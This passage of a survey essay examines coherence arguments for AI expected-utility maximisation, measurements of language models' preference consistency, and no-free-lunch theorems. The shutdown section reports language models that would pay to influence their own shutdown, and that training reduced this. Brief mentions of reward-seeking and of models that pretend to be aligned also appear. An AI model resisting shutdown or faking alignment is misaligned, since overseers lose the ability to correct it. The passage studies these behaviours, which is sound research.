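| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the rules of probability lead an agent to accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and a link to losses |
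| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no possible circumstances | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem, by the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to showing that capable agents must maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky says that his own demonstrations are not proofs and that, as far as he understands it, Wald's theorem is the real argument. But the theorem assumes complete preferences, so it can't show that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies.

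Under Thornley's post, one commenter called his definition of a coherence theorem "simply a bad definition". The commenter used the term for any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property, which would include the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also uses the term broadly, for both results about dominated strategies and results that map coherent decisions onto a mathematical structure. Another commenter compared Thornley's title to denying that impossibility theorems about voting exist because someone disputes their assumptions.

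Thornley replied that if we adopt the broader definition, coherence theorems exist but the first premise is still false. He also explained that he was attacking a weak version of that premise, according to which every agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation, even if that situation never arises. Another reader proved a small theorem showing that an agent that can't be money-pumped has no cycles in its preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it doesn't establish completeness, which the reader's model assumes by giving the agent a price for every possible swap.

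Thornley is right about the point that matters for AI. A reader who meets the argument in its usual form will think that mathematicians have proved something they haven't, although Thornley's title is provocative and someone who knows the literature could read "coherence theorem" more charitably. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the inference from avoiding exploitation to acting as if maximising expected utility, and he thinks that the way it fails can teach us how to model advanced AI systems. His view of money pumps differs somewhat from Thornley's, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on Thornley's rule.

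A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023), states the missing theorem precisely and gives a counterexample. A player can pass and get a middling outcome, or play and name a whole number. If the number matches a hidden one, the outcome is bad. Otherwise it is good. Passing is undominated, since any number the player names might be the hidden one, but it never maximises expected utility. Suppose the good outcome has utility 1, passing has utility 0 and the bad outcome has utility −1,000,000. At most 1,000,001 numbers can each have a probability of 1/1,000,001 or more, so the player can always name a less likely number, which gives playing a higher expected utility than passing. The same reasoning works for any utilities that rank the three outcomes in the same order.

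The player in this example has a complete ranking of the three outcomes, so incompleteness isn't the only obstacle. But the proof needs an unlimited supply of numbers, and the post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a maximum length. One commenter also thought "undominated" was too weak a standard, because a player can meet it while refusing every good bet that could lose. That is a fair complaint about the player, but it's hard to say what makes a bet good without assuming the probabilities and utilities that the theorem was supposed to derive.

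### Wentworth's theorem

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) uses a deterministic MDP instead of trades or money pumps. The agent acts until a fixed time T, and only the state at time T has value.

Suppose such an agent can move between a kitchen, a bedroom and a hall at every step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there, although it could have reached either of the other rooms. The policy can be optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as either of the others. The same reasoning applies to the bedroom and the hall, so all three rooms must have the same value. But then every policy is optimal, so the values don't explain why the agent stays where it is.

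Wentworth proves that some policies, including this one, are optimal only if all the final states have equal value. These are exactly the policies whose choices contradict each other in a chain that connects all the final states. The result also holds approximately. If staying put comes within ε of the best achievable value from every room, the values of the rooms can differ by at most ε. The theorem may therefore still apply to an imperfectly optimised network.

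Much of this content comes from the ban on rewards before time T. If the agent could receive rewards along the way, staying put would be optimal for a reward function that rewarded staying put. The lack of randomness makes the proof much easier, but without probabilities the theorem can't show that an agent maximises *expected* utility. Wentworth acknowledges that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in, as any real AI system will be.

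A policy can be incoherent in Wentworth's sense without ever leaving the agent worse off by its own preferences. For example, an agent with Thornley's preferential gap may take the album when the alternative is the egg and $10, the egg when the alternative is the album, and the egg and $10 when the alternative is the egg alone. These choices are consistent only with equal values for all three outcomes, but the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

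A defender of the coherence argument has a good answer to this example. Suppose the agent doesn't know which choice it will face, and is equally likely to face the egg and $10 against the album or the album against the egg alone. It has four plans:

| If offered the egg and $10 or the album | If offered the album or the egg alone | Overall prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Album | Egg | Even chance of the album or the egg |
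| Egg and $10 | Album | Even chance of the album or the egg and $10 |
| Album | Album | The album for certain |
| Egg and $10 | Egg | Even chance of the egg and $10 or the egg |

The plan in the top row is worse than the one below it, because it gives the same chance of the album and the agent misses out on $10 the rest of the time. Each of the other three plans fits a complete ranking of the outcomes. Remembering what it has turned down won't help the agent here, since it faces only one choice.

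This argument supports completeness better than the money pump does, and an optimiser that improves average results over many situations might well create this kind of pressure. But the argument assumes that the agent cares only about the probability of each outcome and accepts independence. An agent that instead compares the plans situation by situation has a preferential gap in both and no reason to reject the top plan.

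### Utility functions over whole histories

Even if a capable agent must maximise expected utility, we may not be able to predict much about what it will do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent always does what the policy prescribes and 0 to all others. The policy is then optimal, even if it makes a robot do nothing but twitch. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this point and concludes that coherence doesn't logically require an agent to be goal-directed.

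The same construction means that a money pump need not leave an agent worse off by its own preferences. Yudkowsky's taxi passenger pays $50 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 to return to Berkeley. The passenger ends up back at the start and $150 poorer, but might like the trip. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with an airline that claims to have money-pumped a customer who flew away and came home.

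Richard Ngo developed the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He noted that people often care about how events unfold over time, and that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about the state of the world at one moment instead. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. There may be no single moment at which the state of the world contains enough evidence to tell whether that has happened.

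Ngo also argued that restricting utility to momentary states isn't enough to make the taxi passenger incoherent. The passenger returns to Berkeley slightly older and with memories of the trip, so the final state differs from the initial one. To call the trip a circle, we have to decide which differences don't matter. The same question about which outcomes to count as different came up in Thorstad's Dreamland. Ngo has since lost confidence in the definitions of coherence he used, though he still stands by the broad argument.

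Wentworth replies that coherence rules out some behaviour once we specify what the utility function is about, and that it was never supposed to mean maximising just any utility function. For example, the passenger has wasted $150 if only money and location matter, and the agent that always stays put is incoherent if only the final room matters. He compares this to an electric field. For any field, there is some arrangement of charges that would produce it, but only certain fields are possible in a vacuum, away from all charges. Similarly, he expects coherence to restrict how an agent acts when the things it cares about are far in the future.

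This answer makes the mathematics work by adding a premise about what the agent cares about. A commenter on Wentworth's post asked why a real superintelligence would belong to the restricted set, and complained that people switch between an unobjectionable claim about representation and a frightening one about the system's internals. The best reason for the premise is that developers train AI agents by rewarding results, such as a working program, and an agent that goes round in circles will often fail to produce them. This is a good reason to expect some concern with outcomes, but it comes from facts about training rather than from the mathematics, and its strength depends on how thoroughly training removes other concerns.

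### What a trained network would have to be like

For the coherence argument to apply to a trained network, at least these bridge assumptions must hold:

- The network has stable preferences over the relevant outcomes, which researchers have begun to measure in language models.
- Those preferences are mainly about future states of the world, described coarsely enough that different routes can lead to the same outcome.
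- Training exposes the network to situations in which incoherence costs it reward, and what it learns there carries over to new situations.
- The repair leads to expected utility maximisation and not to something else.

The assumption about exposure is stronger than it looks. A language model's reward typically arrives only at the end of a task and is not discounted. A model that changes a line of code, changes it back and then finishes the job can therefore earn as much as one that went straight to the answer, unless it hits a length limit or is penalised for wasted steps. Training would discourage detours that cause failure, but not necessarily harmless ones. It would put even less pressure on gaps in the model's preferences between outcomes it never has to choose between.

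The pizza customer could also stop the losses in more than one way. They could rank the three toppings consistently, refuse all swaps after the first, or learn to recognise this particular trader. Gradient updates have no special tendency to produce a consistent ranking, although they might produce one if the network meets so many different money pumps that a separate fix for each becomes unwieldy. This is a claim about inductive bias, which none of the theorems in Thornley's list covers.

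### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

If an agent can have preferential gaps without being exploitable, developers might be able to use those gaps for safety. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would try to do well however long it runs, but would have no reason to spend resources on delaying shutdown, since spending them would leave it worse off at every run length.

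Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward function designed to produce this pattern. It reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified example, an agent that can't remember earlier runs chooses short or long in each of ten runs. Each run earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier run of the same length. Choosing at random earns about 8.0 in total on average, compared with about 6.5 for always choosing the same length. In the paper's experiments, simple agents navigating small grids learned to choose randomly between lengths and still pursue their goals effectively within each.

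Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their deep agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a more conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. They also tested two language models on a kind of choice absent from their training, in which the model could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. After training, the average probability that the model would do so had fallen from 0.62 to 0.30 for Alibaba's Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Meta's Llama. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

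These results are encouraging evidence that training can make a model more neutral about shutdown without making it less useful, although a 30% chance of paying to interfere would still be far too high in a system that could do real damage. They are weaker evidence about the coherence argument. The reward function adds up rewards over a series of runs, so an agent that chooses randomly between lengths may be maximising expected reward over the series. Its preferences are incomplete only if we treat each run as a separate outcome. The coherence argument also concerns much stronger optimisation. To test that, researchers could continue training such models on difficult tasks, without the special reward, and see whether the neutrality lasts.

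## How consistent the preferences of language models are

If the coherence argument is right, language models should look more like expected utility maximisers as they grow more capable. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how consistent models' preferences are, and their results appear to conflict. Some found that consistency rises with capability, while others found no clear trend or found that it falls.

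### Fitting a utility function to stated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

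They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if x is one unit above y on average and both variances are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

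This function fitted the choices of more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles like the pizza customer's. Random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also valued gambles in a way that was closer to the expected utility of the prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

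The fit uses 1,000 numbers to describe 124,750 possible pairs, so haphazard preferences would fit badly. But a forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and check whether the model then reliably chooses it.

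Fitting one utility function also treats any remaining inconsistency as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) questioned this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, which tested seven open-weight models. Suppose a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. If it chooses by comparing one fixed score per item, with the same kind of random noise added to each score, it must pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule more often than chance could explain. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted their choices better.

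The utility model of Mazeika and colleagues allows some items to be noisier than others, which can break the rule, so a violation doesn't refute their fit. Cycles in a model's majority choices are harder to explain. When Chawla and colleagues asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

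The researchers suggest that a model contains many perspectives, inherited from the people who wrote its training text. But their method also found about five rankings in one small model's answers about which of two cities has more people. Cities have only one correct order by population, so multiple rankings don't always reflect multiple sets of values.

### Whether preferences extend to new cases

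Any set of choices among finitely many options fits some utility function if the choices have no cycles. Stable values require more. If a model prefers one outcome to another for some reason, it should usually keep that preference when the reason becomes stronger. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with statements from *Utility Engineering*.

The researchers turned each statement into a ladder of seven versions that differ in one respect, ordered from worst to best. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the ladders, and 100 remained after checks by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers had each tested model compare every version with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same statement. For each ladder and outside statement, the seven win rates form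 a curve, which gives 3,000 curves per model. A model's score is the percentage of its curves that never fall as the versions improve.

The table gives the scores of the models tested both with and without reasoning, which here means writing out a chain of thought before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
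| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions. The full-size model scored 16 points higher than Nano without reasoning and almost the same with it. Reasoning added 17 to 33 points at each size. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. This holds for the GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with it. They also conjecture, but did not test, that training a small model to imitate a larger one makes it more coherent.

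The score is strict in that a curve fails if any of its six steps goes down. If each step were independently right 95% of the time, only about 74% of curves would pass. A fall from 90% to 80% counts as a failure even though the model still prefers both versions to the other statement. A model can therefore do badly on this test and still have very few cycles of the kind Mazeika and colleagues counted.

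In another way the score is lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its curves were notably flat on average. This may be sensible, since the quality of a generator should not matter much if the alternative is saving lives. Still, a high score can reflect either well-ordered preferences or indifference to the feature that varies, which makes comparisons between models hard to interpret.

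When the researchers had the models choose directly between versions of the same statement, the models chose the better one 97% of the time on average. But their preferences don't combine into the precise ordering that a single utility function would give.

### Reading utilities from token probabilities

Researchers usually have to infer utilities from choices, but Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, showed how to read them from inside a model that answers with a single token. The model gives each possible token i a score uᵢ, called a logit, and picks it with probability proportional to e^(uᵢ/τ), where τ is the temperature. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses the same way, with expected utilities in place of logits. Economists also use this formula for a person who adds a certain kind of random noise to the utility of each option and picks the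 highest total. If a model answers "A" or "B" to choose between two options, the logits of those tokens can therefore serve as the options' utilities. If A's logit is 2 higher, the model picks A over B about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5.

This equivalence is exact, but it would also hold for a model that answered nonsensically, because ranking the answers to a single prompt by their logits can never produce a cycle. Testing whether a model has a stable utility function requires checking whether its logits are consistent across different prompts.

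Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose, without reasoning, between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They read the logits of the seven open-weight models directly and estimated the choice probabilities of the five closed models, mostly by asking repeatedly. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Requirement | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity: a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely to win | 1.000 for every model |
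| Continuity: as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one, it passes a point of indifference | 1.000 for every model |
| Transitivity: choices between pairs form a consistent ranking | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity: two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a clearly worse third portfolio doesn't change the odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

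The last requirement differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the extra portfolio changed the odds by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster also score "completeness", but by this they mean that the model answers with one of the labels offered, so a high score doesn't rule out preferential gaps.

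The low reflexivity scores come from models that favour a particular label or position. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. But a trader could repeatedly offer a portfolio with a slightly lower return and always put it in the favoured position. Nobody has tested whether the models would accept, and the scores for monotonicity, continuity and transitivity can't show this because the researchers first averaged out the effect of position. Mazeika and colleagues also combined the results from both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would appear coherently indifferent in their data.

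The fitted utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with 30%. The riskier portfolio has the higher utility for Qwen (8.9 against 6.6) and the safer one for Ministral (2.9 against 0.5).

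Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned a small Llama model towards two chosen values of β, and its choices closely matched both. A model can thus acquire a consistent attitude to risk from training on choices that express one, without ever losing anything through inconsistency. However, the experiments cover only quick choices about one kind of investment, and reasoning might change the results.

### Whether errors are consistent

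Consistency can also be a property of a model's mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked whether capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's average error over repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and three models answer it many times:

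| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 and 13 equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 and 15 equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The share of error that comes from variance can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 1 to 0.5, the error drops from 10 to 1.5, but the share from variance rises from 10% to 33%.

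Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included exam questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. The share of error from variance was higher on questions that took more reasoning, partly because those questions are harder. But the share was also higher among longer attempts at the same question, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

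However, giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share for all of them except Sonnet 4. Extra thinking therefore doesn't seem to make a model erratic. A model may instead think for longer when it is struggling with a problem. This also makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Ajayi and colleagues, who compared models with and without reasoning rather than long and short chains of thought.

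As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

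Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. If the third model in the table averaged four answers at a time, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and the share from 31% to 10%. An agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited, because a model with the fixed goal of answering correctly may still guess differently each time when it doesn't know the answer, and its errors would then come mostly from variance. They also believe the training objective in their tasks was close to what people intended. Where it isn't, they worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve. For example, a reward-seeking model's errors would consistently favour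 what the grader rewards.

The findings on capability conflict much less once we account for the different things the researchers measured. A chess player may always prefer a win to a draw, a draw to a loss, and a larger prize to a smaller one. These preferences contain no cycles, and the player would do well on a ladder of prizes, but might still blunder in a different way in every game. More practice could make the blunders rarer without making them more alike. Similarly, a language model can have a stable ranking of outcomes, apply it imprecisely to new ones, and make erratic mistakes on hard tasks.

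### Choices with something at stake

*Utility Engineering* bears most directly on the conclusion of the coherence argument because it tests for both cycles and expected utility. Buchanan and Foster test some of the same conditions in a narrower setting. The ladders are relevant to whether consistency carries over to new situations. The consistency of errors has little to do with preferences.

None of the four studies tests the argument's claim that optimisation removes incoherence because incoherent choices lead to losses. The models lost nothing by ranking outcomes inconsistently. If larger models rank them more consistently, the cause is probably something else, such as a better understanding of the questions or what they learned from their training text.

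In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose, so the choices had some consequence. More capable models had fewer preference cycles when choosing which questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation weakened to −0.60 when models that strongly favoured options in one position were excluded. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer to include these models because a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause.

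A model's decisions can also differ from its own account of them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave four models medical cases and let them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked each model how likely the illness was, then estimated the penalty it seemed to attach to each kind of mistake. Choosing the option with the lowest expected penalty under these estimates matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. Using the penalties that the models reported instead matched only 24% to 60%.

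Yamin and colleagues also found that adding a model's own probability estimate to the prompt substantially changed the trade-offs its decisions implied. The estimate contained no new evidence about the patient, so an expected utility maximiser would have kept the same trade-offs.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether stated preferences motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know about the promise preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the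 models to make a strong effort produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't entirely ignore the promise. Their work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful, perhaps because of their safety training. Zhou and Ackerman infer that coherent choices between outcomes don't show that a model will work towards the outcomes it chooses. This is a fair conclusion for the models and tasks they tested, and it means that even a utility function that fits a model's choices well may be little help in predicting what the model will do as an agent.

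To test the coherence argument, researchers would have to set tasks in which incoherent choices reduce something that training rewards. For example, an agent could have $100 to complete a software project and rent one of three computers, which differ in memory, speed and storage. During the project, a vendor repeatedly offers to exchange the agent's computer for a different one if it pays $1, sometimes listing the new one first and sometimes second. If the project's needs stay the same, an agent that pays to return to a computer it had before has wasted money, and enough of these swaps will make the project fail. Researchers could measure how much money models of different capability waste this way.

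Researchers could then train copies of one model on many such projects, charging only some copies for swaps and rewarding only finished projects. If the argument is right, the copies charged for swaps should stop losing money and rank unfamiliar goods more consistently than the others. If they stopped losing money just by refusing every swap, training would have removed the exploitation without producing an expected utility maximiser.

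## No-free-lunch theorems and arguments that count possible networks

A model that learned to stop losing money on swaps would rank unfamiliar goods consistently only if what it learned generalised, or carried over to cases absent from its training. No-free-lunch theorems appear to show that no learner generalises better than any other, and some people have concluded from this that general intelligence is impossible. A related argument, which counts the possible networks that would do well in training, has led others to think that training will probably produce a network that only pretends to be aligned. Both arguments depend on how much weight each possibility gets.

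### The theorem in a small case

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves the best-known no-free-lunch theorem about learning from labelled examples. Similar theorems exist for search problems and for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorem. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and guesses the labels of the rest. If all ways of labelling the inputs are equally likely, every learner has the same expected error rate on those guesses. With k possible labels, this rate is (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for yes/no labels and 90% for ten labels.

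A case with eight inputs is small enough to check by hand. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight inputs "yes" or "no". Once a learner has seen five of the labels, there are 2³ = 8 ways to label the other three, all equally likely. Suppose the learner guesses yes, yes, no:

| True labels | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 3 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 2 |
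| no, yes, yes | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 2 |
| no, no, yes | 0 |
| no, no, no | 1 |

The learner gets 12 of the 24 labels right, or 50%. Any other guesses would do equally well, because each of the three labels is "yes" in four rows and "no" in the other four. It therefore makes no difference how the learner uses the five labels it has seen.

Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some labelled examples and picking the method that makes the fewest errors on them. Wolpert showed that picking the method with the *most* errors would do just as well on average. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a similar point about tests. If we draw guesses at random until we find a set that is also right about a sixth input, we should still expect to get only half of the last two right.

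The proof depends on the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Under that assumption, the labels a learner has seen provide no evidence about the others. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who had seen a blue sky for 1,000 years would then have to think a green sky just as likely tomorrow.

A small departure from this premise can make learning worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some rule makes all eight labels "yes", and otherwise all 256 labellings are equally likely. A learner that sees five yeses and guesses "yes" for the rest has about an 89% chance of being right on each. Lattimore and Hutter's proof that learning can beat chance similarly gives extra weight to simple labellings. However, some uneven weightings are symmetric enough that all learners still do equally well.

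In another version, from a 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly although another learner would do perfectly. This version doesn't assume that all labellings are equally likely. It is a worst-case result, so its practical importance depends on whether such tasks come up. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, also point out that learners in these theorems work from data alone. Many standard methods also need a model from the user, such as a straight line to fit through some points, and the user can choose one that suits the problem.

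### Whether real data look random

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested the premise against real data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. Most strings have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, the chance of drawing one that can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter is at most about 1 in 500,000.

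Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but compressing a file gives an upper limit on it. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program needed to decompress it. If the text were a uniform random draw, the probability of compressing it to that size or smaller would be less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed size was 836.7 megabytes, so much of the saving came from structure in the reviews rather than from an inefficient file format.

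This doesn't refute the premise by itself, because the theorem is about labels. Reviews could be ordinary English and still have random star ratings. Goldblum and colleagues therefore used trained networks to compress the labels too. Recording one of ten equally common labels takes about 3.3 bits, but if a network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, recording it takes about 0.15 bits. For 50,000 images, the total would fall from about 166,000 bits to 7,600, so the labels are compressible if the network can be described in fewer than the roughly 158,000 bits saved. In the experiments, the labels were compressible in this way for two standard image datasets and most of the tabular datasets.

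The same bias also helped with very different subjects. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained a network designed for photographs on them. The network predicted the labels well, even though the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing.

They then looked for a preference for simplicity in language models. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. They also had versions of the older GPT-2 generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits, and measured the length of the shortest block that produces each sequence by repetition:

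| Source of the sequences | Average length of the shortest block |
|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2 Base | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2 Medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2 Large | 46.34 |

The trained models clearly favoured repetition, and the larger ones did so more strongly. Goldblum and colleagues stress that the untrained models also differ from a uniform draw. That difference is far too consistent to be chance, but it is less than half a percent, so most of the preference in this test came from training on text. The measure is also narrow, since it counts fifty 0s followed by fifty 1s as maximally complex, although that sequence is easy to describe. The untrained models showed a clearer preference on sequences of ten digits.

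Even with these reservations, the evidence against the uniform premise is very strong. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which inductive biases to build into a model. That seems right for predicting how well a network will do on ordinary data.

It is less clear why the bias of networks suits the world so well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) warns against calling a mathematical property "simplicity" and then treating a preference for it as an application of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Smoothness and a short program, for example, are different properties. The paper considers that such a preference may work because the world itself is simple, or because the way people collect and classify data makes it simple. For example, people tend to photograph one object at a time and put it near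 the middle. If data preparation explains much of the success, a network's bias might suit its training data better than it suits situations that nobody prepared.

### The theorem as a proof that general intelligence is impossible

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network software, cited the theorem to argue that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He reasoned that no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. This was part of his case against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly design better and better successors.

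The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to establish limits on AI was a bad sign. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a fuller answer in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He compared several rules for predicting a sequence of coin tosses:

- One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others.
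- Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After a few hundred tosses, it does nearly as well as the first rule on that rule's favourite coin, and it adapts to any other bias too.
- A person can also notice a pattern such as heads, tails, tails, repeated over and over. Laplace's rule would just settle on a probability of 1/3 for heads.

If all sequences are equally likely, none of these rules is better than another. Even after 1,000 heads in a row, the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads. But in a world where coins have stable biases and processes repeat, the rules lower down the list succeed in more situations. Yudkowsky notes that a good general rule needn't do much worse than the others even on truly random sequences, because it soon gives each outcome a probability near 50%.

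People are general in a limited sense. Yudkowsky points out that they can work on the Moon, although they didn't evolve there, because it has enough in common with the Earth. They would do badly in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but AI systems don't need to work in such a universe.

People still make this argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the theorem against definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes more carefully that any claim about general learning presupposes some distribution of tasks. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in December 2025 that human intelligence only seems general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted that any finite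 system has to specialise to some degree, but accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Hassabis's distinction is enough to answer the argument from the theorem. A system could outperform people at every task anyone cares about and still do no better than chance on average over all possible labellings, almost all of which are noise. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect AI to stop at any particular level of ability.

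### Counting the models that would scheme

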